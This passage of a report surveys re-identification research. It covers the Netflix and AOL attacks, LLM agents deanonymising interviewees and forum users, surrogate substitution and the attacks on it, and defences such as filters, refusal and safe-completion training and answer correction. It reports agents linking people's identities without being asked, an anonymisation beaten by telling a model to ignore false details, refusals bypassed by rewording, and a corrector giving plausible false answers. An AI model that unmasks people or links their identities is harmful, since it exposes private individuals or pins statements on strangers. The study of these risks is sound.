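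Their method scores each record on how well it fits what the adversary knows and reports a match only if the best score is good enough. Otherwise it gives no answer. It tolerates dates that the adversary has wrong by two weeks and some ratings that are wrong altogether. A publisher therefore gains little by adding small errors to the data, and large errors would spoil it for the contest.

The study also undermined a common defence called k-anonymity. The publisher decides which attributes an outsider might know, such as age and ZIP code, then blurs them until each record shares its combination of values with at least k − 1 others. The publisher can't list such attributes for film ratings, because a colleague may know about one film and a sister about another, and either can use what they know to find the rest. Blurring thousands of films until the records match would make the data useless.

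Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database as a real source of names, and they reported finding known users' records, along with signs of their political preferences. This part of the evidence is thin. El Emam and colleagues list a 2008 attack, apparently this one, as identifying 2 people out of 50, with neither match verified. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knows a little about a subscriber can usually find their record, but not how often a stranger would know that much.

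### How often attacks have succeeded

El Emam and colleagues looked for every published attack that had re-identified people and found fourteen, eleven of them carried out by researchers. On average, the attacks identified 26% of the records, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 48%. Individual results varied enormously. The attack on the governor's data identified one person out of 135,000, while some small studies identified more than three-quarters of the people in them.

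Only two of the fourteen attacks targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard. In the one that involved health records, a team commissioned by the US government bought commercial data and tried to match it with about 15,000 patients' records that met the Safe Harbor standard. The hospital system confirmed two matches, or 0.013% of the records. The review concludes that the well-known failures mostly involved poorly prepared data.

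In a 2015 correction, El Emam and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all the review's contributors did consulting work on de-identification. The review sets out its evidence attack by attack, though, so readers can check the count. A bigger limitation is that one small success rate is weak evidence about other kinds of data. The Safe Harbor standard removes or coarsens particular fields, but in a doctor's note or an interview, any sentence might identify someone. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* points out that none of the review's attacks on health data involved doctors' notes.

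The review also covers a period when re-identifying people took skill and patience. Barth-Jones relies on that difficulty when calling the work expensive, time-consuming and rarely successful.

### Language-model agents

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as web search. It can read an interview, pick out unusual details, search for them and check the results, roughly as the reporters did with AOL's logs.

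In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI. An AI interviewer conducted them, and Anthropic redacted some details before publication. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to select the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned a publication and another to search the web for each publication. Li confirmed that the second model found the right publication for six of the 24. Some of the six were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee.

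Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Li warns that more interviewees may become identifiable over time, because some described work that wasn't published yet. The interviews include doubts about the speakers' own skills and criticism of colleagues, so being identified could hurt them. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

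In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that they had used a similar method to identify nine of 33 scientists who had discussed past research in interviews. Nobody can fully verify these matches because the true names are secret. For a test with known answers, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their agent named 226 of these people correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

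People who link their accounts to their real names don't try hard to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous users to be harder to find. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should carry over to those users better than the success rate. In another test, they searched a large set of LinkedIn profiles for each forum user's match. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for a method adapted from the Netflix attack. But when they tried to link people's accounts across Reddit's film forums, the system found only 2.8% at the same level of accuracy.

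Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited the older cases in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. For Netflix, they gave AI agents two of a subscriber's ratings, with errors added, and a pool of 1,000 records. GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. The original method's success rate was 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed for larger date errors. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. The pool was much smaller than the real dataset, which makes the task easier, but the agents had only general instructions, while the original method needed careful design.

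From AOL's search data, Ko and colleagues removed the histories in which users had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. This addresses the objection to the Thelma Arnold case. They then chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent with web search. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence. They had selected histories rich in clues, so the result doesn't show that an agent could identify a quarter of all AOL users.

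They also found that agents sometimes link people when nobody has asked them to. In one experiment, agents received two tables of ten people each, with exactly one person in both, and an ordinary business question about the data. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 70–80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0–25%. The questions required both tables, so some matching was necessary, but an analyst who wasn't trying to identify anyone could still be given a person's identity this way.

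### Telling guesses from successes

The Anthropic interviews can't show how many people an attack misses or how often it names the wrong person. To address this, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews for *AgentDoxx* about real people whose identities they knew. They used public information about these people, who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. Human judges couldn't tell the artificial interviews from real ones.

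Wen and Li tested fifteen model set-ups, and the five best each identified 47–48% of the people. When a person's name appeared in the search results, the agent recognised it 91% of the time overall. Getting the name to appear was harder, and even the best searcher managed it for only 53% of the interviews.

Blocking web search doesn't fully prevent re-identification. Without any search, three models with freely downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Keeping a website's pages out of search engines doesn't remove what models have already learned from them.

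The agents' own confidence ratings make the attack more practical, because an adversary can discard every name not marked as high-confidence. For the six strongest set-ups, only 18–45% of all the names offered were right, compared with 89–97% of the high-confidence ones. People whom agents wrongly name are also at risk. When the right person appeared in the search results but the agent chose someone else, it usually named a specific stranger, who might then be held responsible for what another person said in an interview.

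These success rates apply to people who have a public presence online. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. This suggests that agents cannot identify everyone, although the figure counts only the matches that the researchers found and could verify.

### Masks, false details and instructions

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 of the artificial interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the figures show how well each defence protects people known to be at risk. The table gives the average success rate of twelve model set-ups.

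| Defence | Characters changed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Delete passages that earlier attacks relied on | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Instruct the agent to protect privacy | none | 21.6% |

The masking software looks for fixed categories such as names, places and dates. Such software is standard for large text datasets, but at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. A job, a project and a length of time can identify someone even in a passage with nothing for the software to mask.

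False details worked better, preventing every model from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name. Realistic false values have other strengths and weaknesses that depend on how consistently an editor uses them.

The privacy instruction has the best score in the table, but unlike the other defences, it leaves the interview unchanged. In 37% of the cases where agents withheld the name, they had already found it while searching. In 58% of those cases, they still described the person in detail, for example by occupation, institution and research area. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never named anyone under the instruction, yet the person's name appeared in its searches for 62% of the interviews, where anyone with access to the search record could read it.

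The instruction's effect also depends on the model: with it, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%. The instruction does nothing against an adversary who runs a model without it, but it can still help a company whose own agents handle sensitive records and might link them to people by accident. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction cut Claude 4.5's unrequested linking from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When users asked it to find a particular person, linking fell from 98% to 3%, but the task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

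### Rewriting the text against an agent

If any detail can identify someone, a defender needs to know which details matter in each text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) describes a system called AURA that uses language models to find them.

In AURA, a model with web search first lists the personal details that could identify this particular speaker, beyond standard ones such as age and occupation. Another model tries to infer those details from the text and rewrites it, repeating this until it can infer nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds. AURA compares the result with the original to find which passages had to change, then discards the rewrite and writes several alternatives for only those passages of the original. It chooses the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses the least useful content.

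Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. After ordinary masking, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. After AURA's full treatment, they identified between zero and seven. An earlier rewriting system that worked from a fixed list of eight personal attributes left 10 to 12 identifiable. Asking a model to anonymise the text left between 11 and 33 identifiable, depending on the request and the attacker.

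To measure the loss of information, the researchers counted how many links between speakers' backgrounds and their statements an analyst could still recover, such as a mid-career biologist's distrust of AI for statistics. AURA preserved 72–76% of these links, compared with 95.6% for masking. It preserved 96–98% of the individual points speakers had made, so most of the loss was in who had made them. AURA therefore suits a study of opinions about AI in general better than one that compares professions.

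Li and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness to the text and mathematically limits what the text can reveal. At the strongest setting, the attackers identified no one, but all of the links were lost too. AURA gives no such guarantee. Its results hold for three attacking models, and Wen and Li's later study used stronger ones, so a publisher who relied on AURA would have to keep testing it against new models.

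It is also hard to predict how much a given treatment will hurt other uses of the text. In *CIPHER*, Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that required combining several police reports, consumer complaints or hospital notes, but not identifying anyone. They compared redacted records with versions in which most of the gaps were filled with plausible false details or, in some cases, the original words. With Llama 3.3, filling the gaps improved the answers in 12 of 21 comparisons and made them worse in eight. It helped most with police reports, but the extra details seemed to distract the model in consumer complaints. The models struggled with both versions, usually because they chose the wrong records.

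An alternative is to leave the text alone and restrict what people can combine it with. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* recommends keeping clinical notes in a secure environment, where approved researchers can analyse them but can't bring in another dataset that contains names. This prevents linkage, although researchers may still recognise someone from memory. Records can only be restricted this way before they are published; AOL's search logs were still available to Ko and colleagues twenty years after their release.

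## Surrogates in text: putting a false value where the true one stood

A surrogate is a realistic false value that replaces a true one, such as a different name in place of a person's real name. Unlike a placeholder such as [PERSON], a good surrogate gives the reader no sign that the text was changed. Hospitals use surrogates when they share doctors' notes with researchers, and some privacy tools use them to keep personal details out of chatbot queries.

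Suppose a hospital wants to release this invented note:

> Dr Patel saw Mary Jones, 54, in Bristol on 3 March. Jones came back on 17 March with the chest pain she first felt while conducting the city's youth orchestra.

The software first looks for identifiers and labels each with a type. For example, it labels "Patel" as a doctor, "Mary Jones" and "Jones" as a patient, and "Bristol" as a place. It labels nothing in the words about the orchestra because they contain no name, date or number.

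After finding the identifiers in a text, a surrogate system picks a false value for each one, by rules that depend on the type of identifier. In *SHIELD* (2026), a dataset of real clinical notes, patients and doctors have believable false names in the same form as their own, and random phone numbers and places replace the real ones. Encryption turns each record number into another of the same length and pattern. Ages stay the same, except that anyone over 89 is listed as 89.

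Chen, Jonnagaddala and colleagues, in *Generation of Surrogates for De-Identification of Electronic Health Records*, describe rules that preserve more of the original. Their software replaces a first name with another of the same sex. It shifts initials a fixed number of letters along the alphabet. With a shift of two, Mary Jones can become Olive Lewis, and a later "MJ" becomes "OL". The software also adds the same random number of days, between 1 and 730, to every date in a patient's records.

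With a step of two letters and a shift of 110 days, the note might come out like this:

> Dr Reid saw Olive Lewis, 54, in Norwich on 21 June. Lewis came back on 5 July with the chest pain that first struck while she was conducting the city's youth orchestra.

### Keeping names consistent

The software needs a rule for deciding which names belong to the same person. Chen and colleagues build a key from the first two letters of each part of a name, which gives MAJO for Mary Jones. Two names count as the same if more than half the letters in their keys agree. This handles variants such as "M Jones", but Mark Johnson's key is also MAJO, so he would get Mary Jones's surrogate.

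The software also has to give the same surrogate each time a real value appears. One way is to draw false names at random and store each in a table with the real name it replaces. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) does this for chatbot queries. The program runs on the user's device, swaps personal details before a query is sent, and puts the real values back into the chatbot's reply. The table stays on the device, encrypted.

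Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, calculate the surrogate instead. HMAC, a function that scrambles a name together with a secret key, determines which false name to use. The same name and key always give the same surrogate, so two departments that share a key can produce matching records without exchanging a table. Without the key, nobody can build a lookup list like the one that works on New York's taxi records. If the key leaks, an adversary can run a telephone directory through the function and see which names produce the surrogate Lewis.

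Either method can go wrong when people's names vary. Maier and colleagues distinguish three problems: collisions, where different people get the same surrogate; fragmentation, where one person gets several surrogates in the same document; and drift, where a person's surrogate changes between documents. Their software ignores titles, punctuation and capitalization, so it treats "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as the same name, but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as different names. It therefore gives Kay Weber two surrogates if a letter uses both forms, and gives two unrelated people the same surrogate if their letters refer to them only as "Weber".

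These errors are common in untidy text. In e-mails from the energy company Enron, the drift rate was 37.7% for people and 48.6% for organisations, and 17.3% of organisations' surrogates collided. In German cardiology letters the drift rate for people was 5.0%, but the researchers had inserted those names themselves and used fewer variants than real letters do. Drift and collisions may confuse an adversary, but they also spoil any study that follows people over time.

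### What a perfect swap leaves behind

Even if the software finds every identifier and never mixes anyone up, the released note still contains a good deal about Mary Jones.

| In the note | In the release | What a reader can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Patel | Dr Reid | A doctor's name stood here |
| Mary Jones, then Jones | Olive Lewis, then Lewis | The patient is a woman, and both sentences are about her |
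| 54 | 54 | Her exact age |
| Bristol | Norwich | She lives in or visits a city |
| 3 March, 17 March | 21 June, 5 July | The visits were 14 days apart |
| Conducting the city's youth orchestra | Unchanged | What she does, and where the pain began |

Consistent surrogates replace a name with the same false name each time, so they preserve how often it occurred. If one false name occurs far more often than the others across a collection, it may stand for a very common real name. Maier and colleagues tried to identify people by matching surrogate frequencies with a public list of name frequencies, but recovered nobody in any of their four collections. When they used the collections' own name frequencies, which a real adversary wouldn't have, they recovered at most one person in each.

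Surrogate names deliberately match the sex of the original names, because researchers may need to know a patient's sex. Hospitals make different choices about ethnic origin. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system that matches sex but not ethnicity. Leaving ethnicity unmatched reveals less about the patient, but it can also give the surname Kowalski to a patient whose family speaks Vietnamese, which may lead a careful reader to suspect that the name is false.

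Shifted dates keep the intervals between them, which researchers need to study the course of an illness. The shift has 730 possible values, or about 9.5 bits of uncertainty, but a single known date can remove nearly all of that uncertainty. Chen and colleagues warn that their software leaves holiday names in place. If a note describes a fall on Christmas Day but dates it 14 April, the shift was either 110 days or about a year longer, and the reader can work out the other dates from that.

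Some surrogates have to stay close to the true value to be useful. When a user asks a chatbot for restaurants near an address, Jathanna's program changes the house number by only two to eight, since a random address would bring up restaurants in the wrong town. The chatbot's operator still learns roughly where the user is.

The story in a description usually reveals the most about who the person is. In *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) took 1,080 short descriptions of 20 British celebrities and replaced names, places, dates and occupations with false ones. GPT-3.5 at first identified none of the celebrities. It repeated the false names or replied that the details made no sense, as in one description of a married ten-year-old with two children. The researchers then told it to ignore details that might be false and focus on things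 like achievements and relationships. It then named the right celebrity on the first try for 50.4% of the descriptions.

Celebrities are easy to identify because a model's training data contains so much about them. But GPT-3.5 is an old model that relied on its training data alone, and agents that search the web have since identified ordinary professionals from their interviews.

### Hiding in plain sight

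No detector finds everything, but surrogates can help hide what it misses. Suppose the software misses the second mention of Jones. With placeholders, the note reads that a doctor saw [PERSON] and that Jones came back, so Jones is obviously a real name. With surrogates, it reads that a doctor saw Olive Lewis and that Jones came back, and Jones could be another invented name.

*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2012) proposed relying on this effect and tested it in a small pilot. Three readers examined 81 clinical notes, and the results suggested that surrogates could conceal about 90% of the real identifiers that the software had missed. Good detectors at the time found 94–98% of identifiers. If readers can spot only a tenth of the rest, a detector that misses 6% exposes 0.6%. Stanford's system relies on the same idea.

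The method works only if real identifiers are rare among the false ones. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a surrogate tool made by Custodian Labs, the company they work for. It replaced 77.8% of the identifiers in a set of artificial medical queries in English and 52.2% in a set of Spanish case reports. They conclude that the tool is not sufficient by itself. A reader who picked a random identifier from the Spanish output and assumed it was real would be right almost half of the time.

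The other results are more favourable. A panel of eleven detectors found 75.9% of the values that the tool replaced and 74.7% of the surrogates, so it recognised false values almost as often as true ones. But the panel found only 59.3% of the identifiers that the tool had missed. Apparently, when one program misses an identifier, others are more likely to miss it too.

An adversary can exploit this. In 2019, several of the people who had proposed hiding in plain sight simulated a "parrot attack" on 800 real clinic notes. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes and trained a new detector on the result. Most of the marked identifiers were surrogates, so the new detector learned to find the kinds of identifier that the hospital's software had found. The attacker then ran it on the other notes and flagged any identifier it missed as probably real. The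 attacker flagged 211 of the 310 real identifiers left in the text, or 68%, but also flagged 191 surrogates.

People did worse without such a program. In a test published in 2020, four readers searched 200 notes for real identifiers. On average they found 27% of them, and 37% of their suspicions were correct. The two readers who worked at the institution where the notes were written found 32%, compared with 22% for the two outsiders.

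These experiments used different texts, but the protection clearly depends on how hard the adversary tries. If a detector misses 6% of identifiers, an adversary could pick out 0.6% of all identifiers at the pilot's rate, 1.6% at the four readers' rate, and about 4% with the parrot attack. Surrogates would also lead the adversary to make many wrong guesses along with the right ones, which placeholders wouldn't do.

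Replacing a name with the same surrogate at every mention can expose a real name that was missed. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) point out that if a note calls the patient Sara six times and Sandy once, Sandy is probably the real name. They suggest varying the surrogates, using software that randomly either repeats the last surrogate or draws a new one at each mention. The six mentions might become Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria, so a leftover Sandy would not stand out, because Ann also appears only once.

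Drawing a new name at every mention hides missed names less well. If the software misses Sandy twice, Sandy may be the only name that occurs more than once. The coin toss repeats enough names by chance to hide a few misses.

Osborne and colleagues simulated this on hospital notes that contained an average of 388 critical identifiers each, where a critical identifier is one that could identify the patient by itself. Even a detector that misses one identifier in a thousand has about a one-in-three chance of missing something in a typical note. At that miss rate, 27.1% of the documents leaked a real identifier under consistent replacement and 0.1% did under the coin toss. When the detector missed 5%, nearly every document with consistent surrogates leaked, and the coin toss did better but no longer came close to preventing leaks.

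The simulation assumes an adversary who only counts how often each value occurs. A parrot attack or a language model can also use the words around a name, and Osborne and colleagues leave those attacks for later work. A reader of their notes can't tell whether Sara, Ann and Maria are one patient or three. Osborne and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on the notes still did about as well at telling whether a symptom belonged to the patient or to someone else. But a historian or a doctor following one person's case would find the text much harder to use.

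### Surrogates and placeholders in the same positions

To compare the two forms fairly, Maier and colleagues put them in the same positions. They used German cardiology letters, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, a collection of news and other texts in three languages, and the Enron e-mails. They recommend replacing anything that any of thirteen detectors marks as an identifier.

This approach replaced all but one of 2,800 mentions of people in the cardiology letters, but it also replaced 13% of the words that weren't identifiers. In the e-mails, it replaced 38% of such words.

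One attack tried to identify people from the words that usually surround their names. It built a profile of these words for each of 3,697 people in the e-mails, then compared each new mention with every profile. It ranked the right person first 71.98% of the time on the original e-mails, but 0.93% of the time after replacement, or 3.94% if the researchers trained it on examples with known answers. Guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time, so some identifying information survived, and training helped the attack use more of it. The success rates after replacement were probably low partly because the software had also replaced many ordinary words.

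In the e-mails, replacing a word only when two detectors agreed left 1,816 names in clear text instead of 152 and raised the untrained attack's success rate to 5.09%.

Another test compared surrogates and placeholders directly. The researchers marked one mention of a person, gave a language model ten names, and asked it to rank them. Guessing would put the right name first 10% of the time. On the original court judgments, the model did so 99.5% of the time. The table shows the results after replacement.

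| Texts | How available the originals are | Right with surrogates | Right with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and other texts | Widely copied | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Court judgments | Public | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| Cardiology letters | Restricted | 8.5% | 12.0% |

Surrogates seem to protect people much better than placeholders, but they can't contain less information. In every court judgment and news text, replacing each surrogate with [PERSON] produced exactly the placeholder version. An adversary can therefore make the same replacement and learn anything they could have learned from the placeholder version. An adversary who does this to the court judgments is back to 34.0%.

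Maier and colleagues think that the model had memorised many of the originals. A placeholder leaves it free to recall who was in the case, but a false name suggests a different answer and interferes with recall. The table fits this explanation, since the gap is wide for texts that a model is likely to have seen in training and small for the restricted medical letters. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody checked which texts the model had memorised.

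Telling the model how the surrogates worked raised its success rate on the judgments from 11.0% to only 16.5%. Removing the false names helped far more than warning the model about them. An audit that only warns the model could therefore make surrogates look safer than they are.

Jathanna reports a similar but smaller difference for chatbot queries. An AI model that tried to recover the original values from 100 queries recovered none from the surrogate versions and 1.53% from the placeholder versions. An adversary can see exactly where to guess when values are replaced with placeholders, but not when they are replaced with surrogates. However, the trial didn't include an adversary who first turned the surrogates into placeholders.

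The better reason to choose surrogates is that they can make a text more useful for some tasks. When a program that finds names and other entities processed the altered cardiology letters, its output agreed with its output on the originals at a score of 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders, largely because the program doesn't recognise [PERSON] as a name. But when the task was to identify which section of a document a passage came from, surrogates lowered the score from 0.749 to 0.677, while placeholders lowered it only to 0.711.

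Careless surrogates can be worse than deletion. Bao and colleagues found that neither method changed accuracy by more than one point when models classified patients' diagnoses. When the models classified patients by age group, deleting the identifiers lowered accuracy by 5–7 points. Surrogates from a common open-source generator, which picks ages at random, lowered it by 14–23 points, since the models treated the false ages as real.

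### Misleading a reader and removing information

The experiments so far mostly measure privacy by how often an adversary fails. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) built an editor to show what is wrong with this measure. They used short patient descriptions from a medical exam dataset, and the target content was each patient's sex.

An ordinary editor blacks out words such as "he", "she", "wife" and "husband". A second version, called SWAP, instead writes the opposite word in the same place, so that "he" becomes "she". Blacking out the swapped words gives the same text as the first editor in 99.7% of the documents. As with surrogates and placeholders, the swapped text contains everything that the blacked-out text does.

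To measure leakage, they asked a language model for the patient's sex, once with the text and once without it. If π is the probability that the model gives to the true answer without the text, and p the probability with it, the leakage is

d = (p − π) / (1 − π),

with any negative result counted as zero. Suppose π is 0.5. A text that raises the probability to 0.9 scores 0.8, and one that leaves it at 0.5 scores zero. A text that lowers it to 0.05 also scores zero, even though the model is now almost certain of something false.

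SWAP had the lowest average leakage of the eight texts that Duong and colleagues compared. For sex alone, it scored 0.241, versus 0.495 for the blacked-out version. Blacking out words leaves other clues, such as an illness that is more common in one sex, so the model's guess still leans towards the true sex for many patients. The swapped words push the guess towards the wrong sex, which counts as zero leakage. SWAP misled the model on 74% of patients, compared with 26% for the blacked-out version. It also did best on a simple count of how often the model was right.

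Telling GPT-4o-mini that someone had swapped the words, without changing the text, raised the average probability it gave to the true sex from 0.252 to 0.769. It then rated the true sex as more likely for 80% of patients. GPT-4o-mini is small and now old, so a current model might recover the true sex more often.

Similarly, GPT-3.5 couldn't identify the celebrities until it knew that some details were false. Misleading a reader works only as long as the reader trusts the text or doesn't know how the editor changed it. Removal has to work even against a reader who knows the editor's method. By that standard, always swapping the sex removes no information from the words it changes, because "she" in the release always means "he" in the original, and a reader who knows the rule can reverse it without a secret key.

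The problem can be detected without telling the model anything, by measuring how often it gives a male patient a higher probability of being male than it gives a female patient. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 if the text is no help and 1 if the model always orders the two correctly. SWAP's AUC was 0.18, so someone who reversed the model's answers would order the patients correctly 82% of the time. Judged by distance from 0.5 in either direction, SWAP fell from first to sixth of the eight. The blacked-out version, at 0.739, was closer to 0.5 but still far from hiding the patients' sex.

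On court judgments, SWAP ranked only fourth by leakage score, contrary to what Duong and colleagues had predicted, though it still came first when they counted the model's correct answers. They recommend reporting AUC beside any leakage score and, whenever the editing rule is public, testing with an adversary who knows it.

That second test is less useful against an editor that makes random choices. Suppose the editor tosses a coin for each patient, writes male words for heads and female words for tails, and keeps no record. Like a witness's name drawn at random, these words reveal nothing about the patient's sex, even to someone who knows the rule. But the editor would still gain on the clipped score for misleading readers, just as SWAP does. It would also give about half of the patients the wrong sex, in notes where the diagnosis may depend on it.

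## Replacing a model's dangerous answer with a safe one

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt and uses a chatbot to help visitors. The chatbot stores the prize's location, locker 11 of 16, and must not reveal it. The museum could have a separate program block any answer that mentions the locker. It could train the chatbot to decline the question or give only general hints. It could also correct the chatbot's answers before visitors see them, or have the chatbot name the wrong locker. All of these methods replace what the visitor reads and leave the prize's location stored in the chatbot.

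AI companies also have to choose between replacing and removing content such as instructions for making weapons. The methods differ in how much they hinder honest users and how much dangerous information they still reveal.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks users' questions, the main model's answers, or both. When it finds forbidden content, the user gets a standard message instead of an answer. The filter does not change the main model. If the filter checks only answers, the main model writes the forbidden text before the filter blocks it.

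Crude filters also stop harmless messages. If the museum blocks every question containing "which locker", visitors can't ask which locker they can use for a coat. If it blocks every answer containing "11", it can't tell them that the café opens at 11.

A filter that checks only the question can miss an answer that reveals sensitive information. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ECO, which detects sensitive questions and garbles them before they reach the model. In a test using questions about invented authors, ECO reduced leaks by just 11.2% when the questions referred to an author only indirectly.

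### Refusals

A developer can also train the model itself to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to judge from the request whether the user meant harm, then either answer in full or refuse outright.

Refusal training made refusals depend heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a material common in fireworks. It refused one and fully answered the other. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will withhold the same information when the request is worded differently.

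Refusals hurt honest users most in subjects such as biology, where a request for potentially dangerous details could come from a student as easily as from someone planning an attack. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, the developer has to either deny the student an answer or risk helping the attacker.

Some researchers keep the refusal but make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers the wording of refusals towards an explanation and safer alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

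### Safe completions

OpenAI adopted what it calls safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to choose between three kinds of reply. It answers harmless questions in full. If a full answer would be too dangerous but a general one is acceptable, it leaves out the details that someone could act on. For example, the museum's chatbot might explain how to read the clues without saying where they lead. If even a general answer would break the rules, the model declines, gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative.

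GPT-5 declined to give any figures in response to the fireworks request that o3 had answered. It pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

The training has two stages. The model first imitates examples in which another model consulted the written safety policy before answering. It then practises by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score is

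r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering good alternatives.

In a made-up example, a complete but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) scores 0, a curt refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) scores 0.1, and a useful overview (h = 0.6, s = 1) scores 0.6. But a complete answer that breaks the policy slightly (h = 1, s = 0.7) scores 0.7, more than the overview. The formula strongly discourages serious violations, but an answer with a minor violation can score higher than a safe one if it is helpful enough.

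OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is asking for advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work. But if the user states an intention to hurt someone, it should withhold even information it would otherwise give.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding some advice to a refusal is enough to gain a point, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and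 general safety advice 2.

Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader. On prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole difference.

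Replacing a dangerous answer with a safe one reduces how many people get nothing, but an honest expert may still need the details that the model leaves out.

### Corrected drafts and false answers

Kim and colleagues propose CURE, a method that checks a model's draft answer before the user sees it. The operator keeps a list of excluded facts, and a search program finds the ones that most resemble the question and the draft. The program passes these facts to a corrector, a small set of extra weights that the operator attaches to the model only for this step. The corrector estimates the probability that the draft reveals one of these facts. If the probability is above a set threshold, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

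Because CURE checks the answer, it can catch a leak even when nothing in the question suggests one. It reduced leaks on indirect questions by 69.2%, leaving nearly a third. It hardly affected other subjects. The model's score on a general knowledge test went from 54.58% to 54.53%, and after the researchers excluded economics, the model answered as many econometrics questions correctly as before.

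The rewritten answer can be plausible but false. In one example, the excluded fact is that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, is a civil engineer. In the corrected replies, he is a renowned artist when the question is direct and a chef when it is indirect.

Kim and colleagues consider CURE's plausible answers an advantage, because some other methods produce gibberish. But an honest user may believe a false answer and repeat it, whereas gibberish is easy to recognise. If the author were a real person, the operator would have protected a private fact by spreading a false claim about them. A wrong answer about a medicine or a chemical could injure someone. Anyone who asks both questions can also notice that the answers disagree.

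False answers leak information if the model always avoids the true one. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, CURE reduced the share of correct answers from 62% to 0.08%, while the model still picked one of the options 97% of the time. Someone who knows about the correction can rule out the chosen option, which leaves three of the four and reveals log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. To leak nothing, the corrector would have to choose at random from all four options, including the correct one.

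The exclusion list is also a risk because it contains everything the operator wants to withhold in one place. The operator has to guard it as carefully as a table that links pseudonyms to real names.

### What the replacement leaves behind

Filters and correctors don't change the model's weights, so all of its knowledge remains. Refusal and safe-completion training do change the weights, but they reward the model for what it writes, whether or not it still knows the answer. Yuan and colleagues' graders read only the user's prompt and the final reply, so their scoring doesn't directly stop the model from working out forbidden details in its reasoning. A service that shows users this reasoning would have to check it as well. One safe reply is also weak evidence that the next will be safe, because a model samples its words and may answer differently another time.

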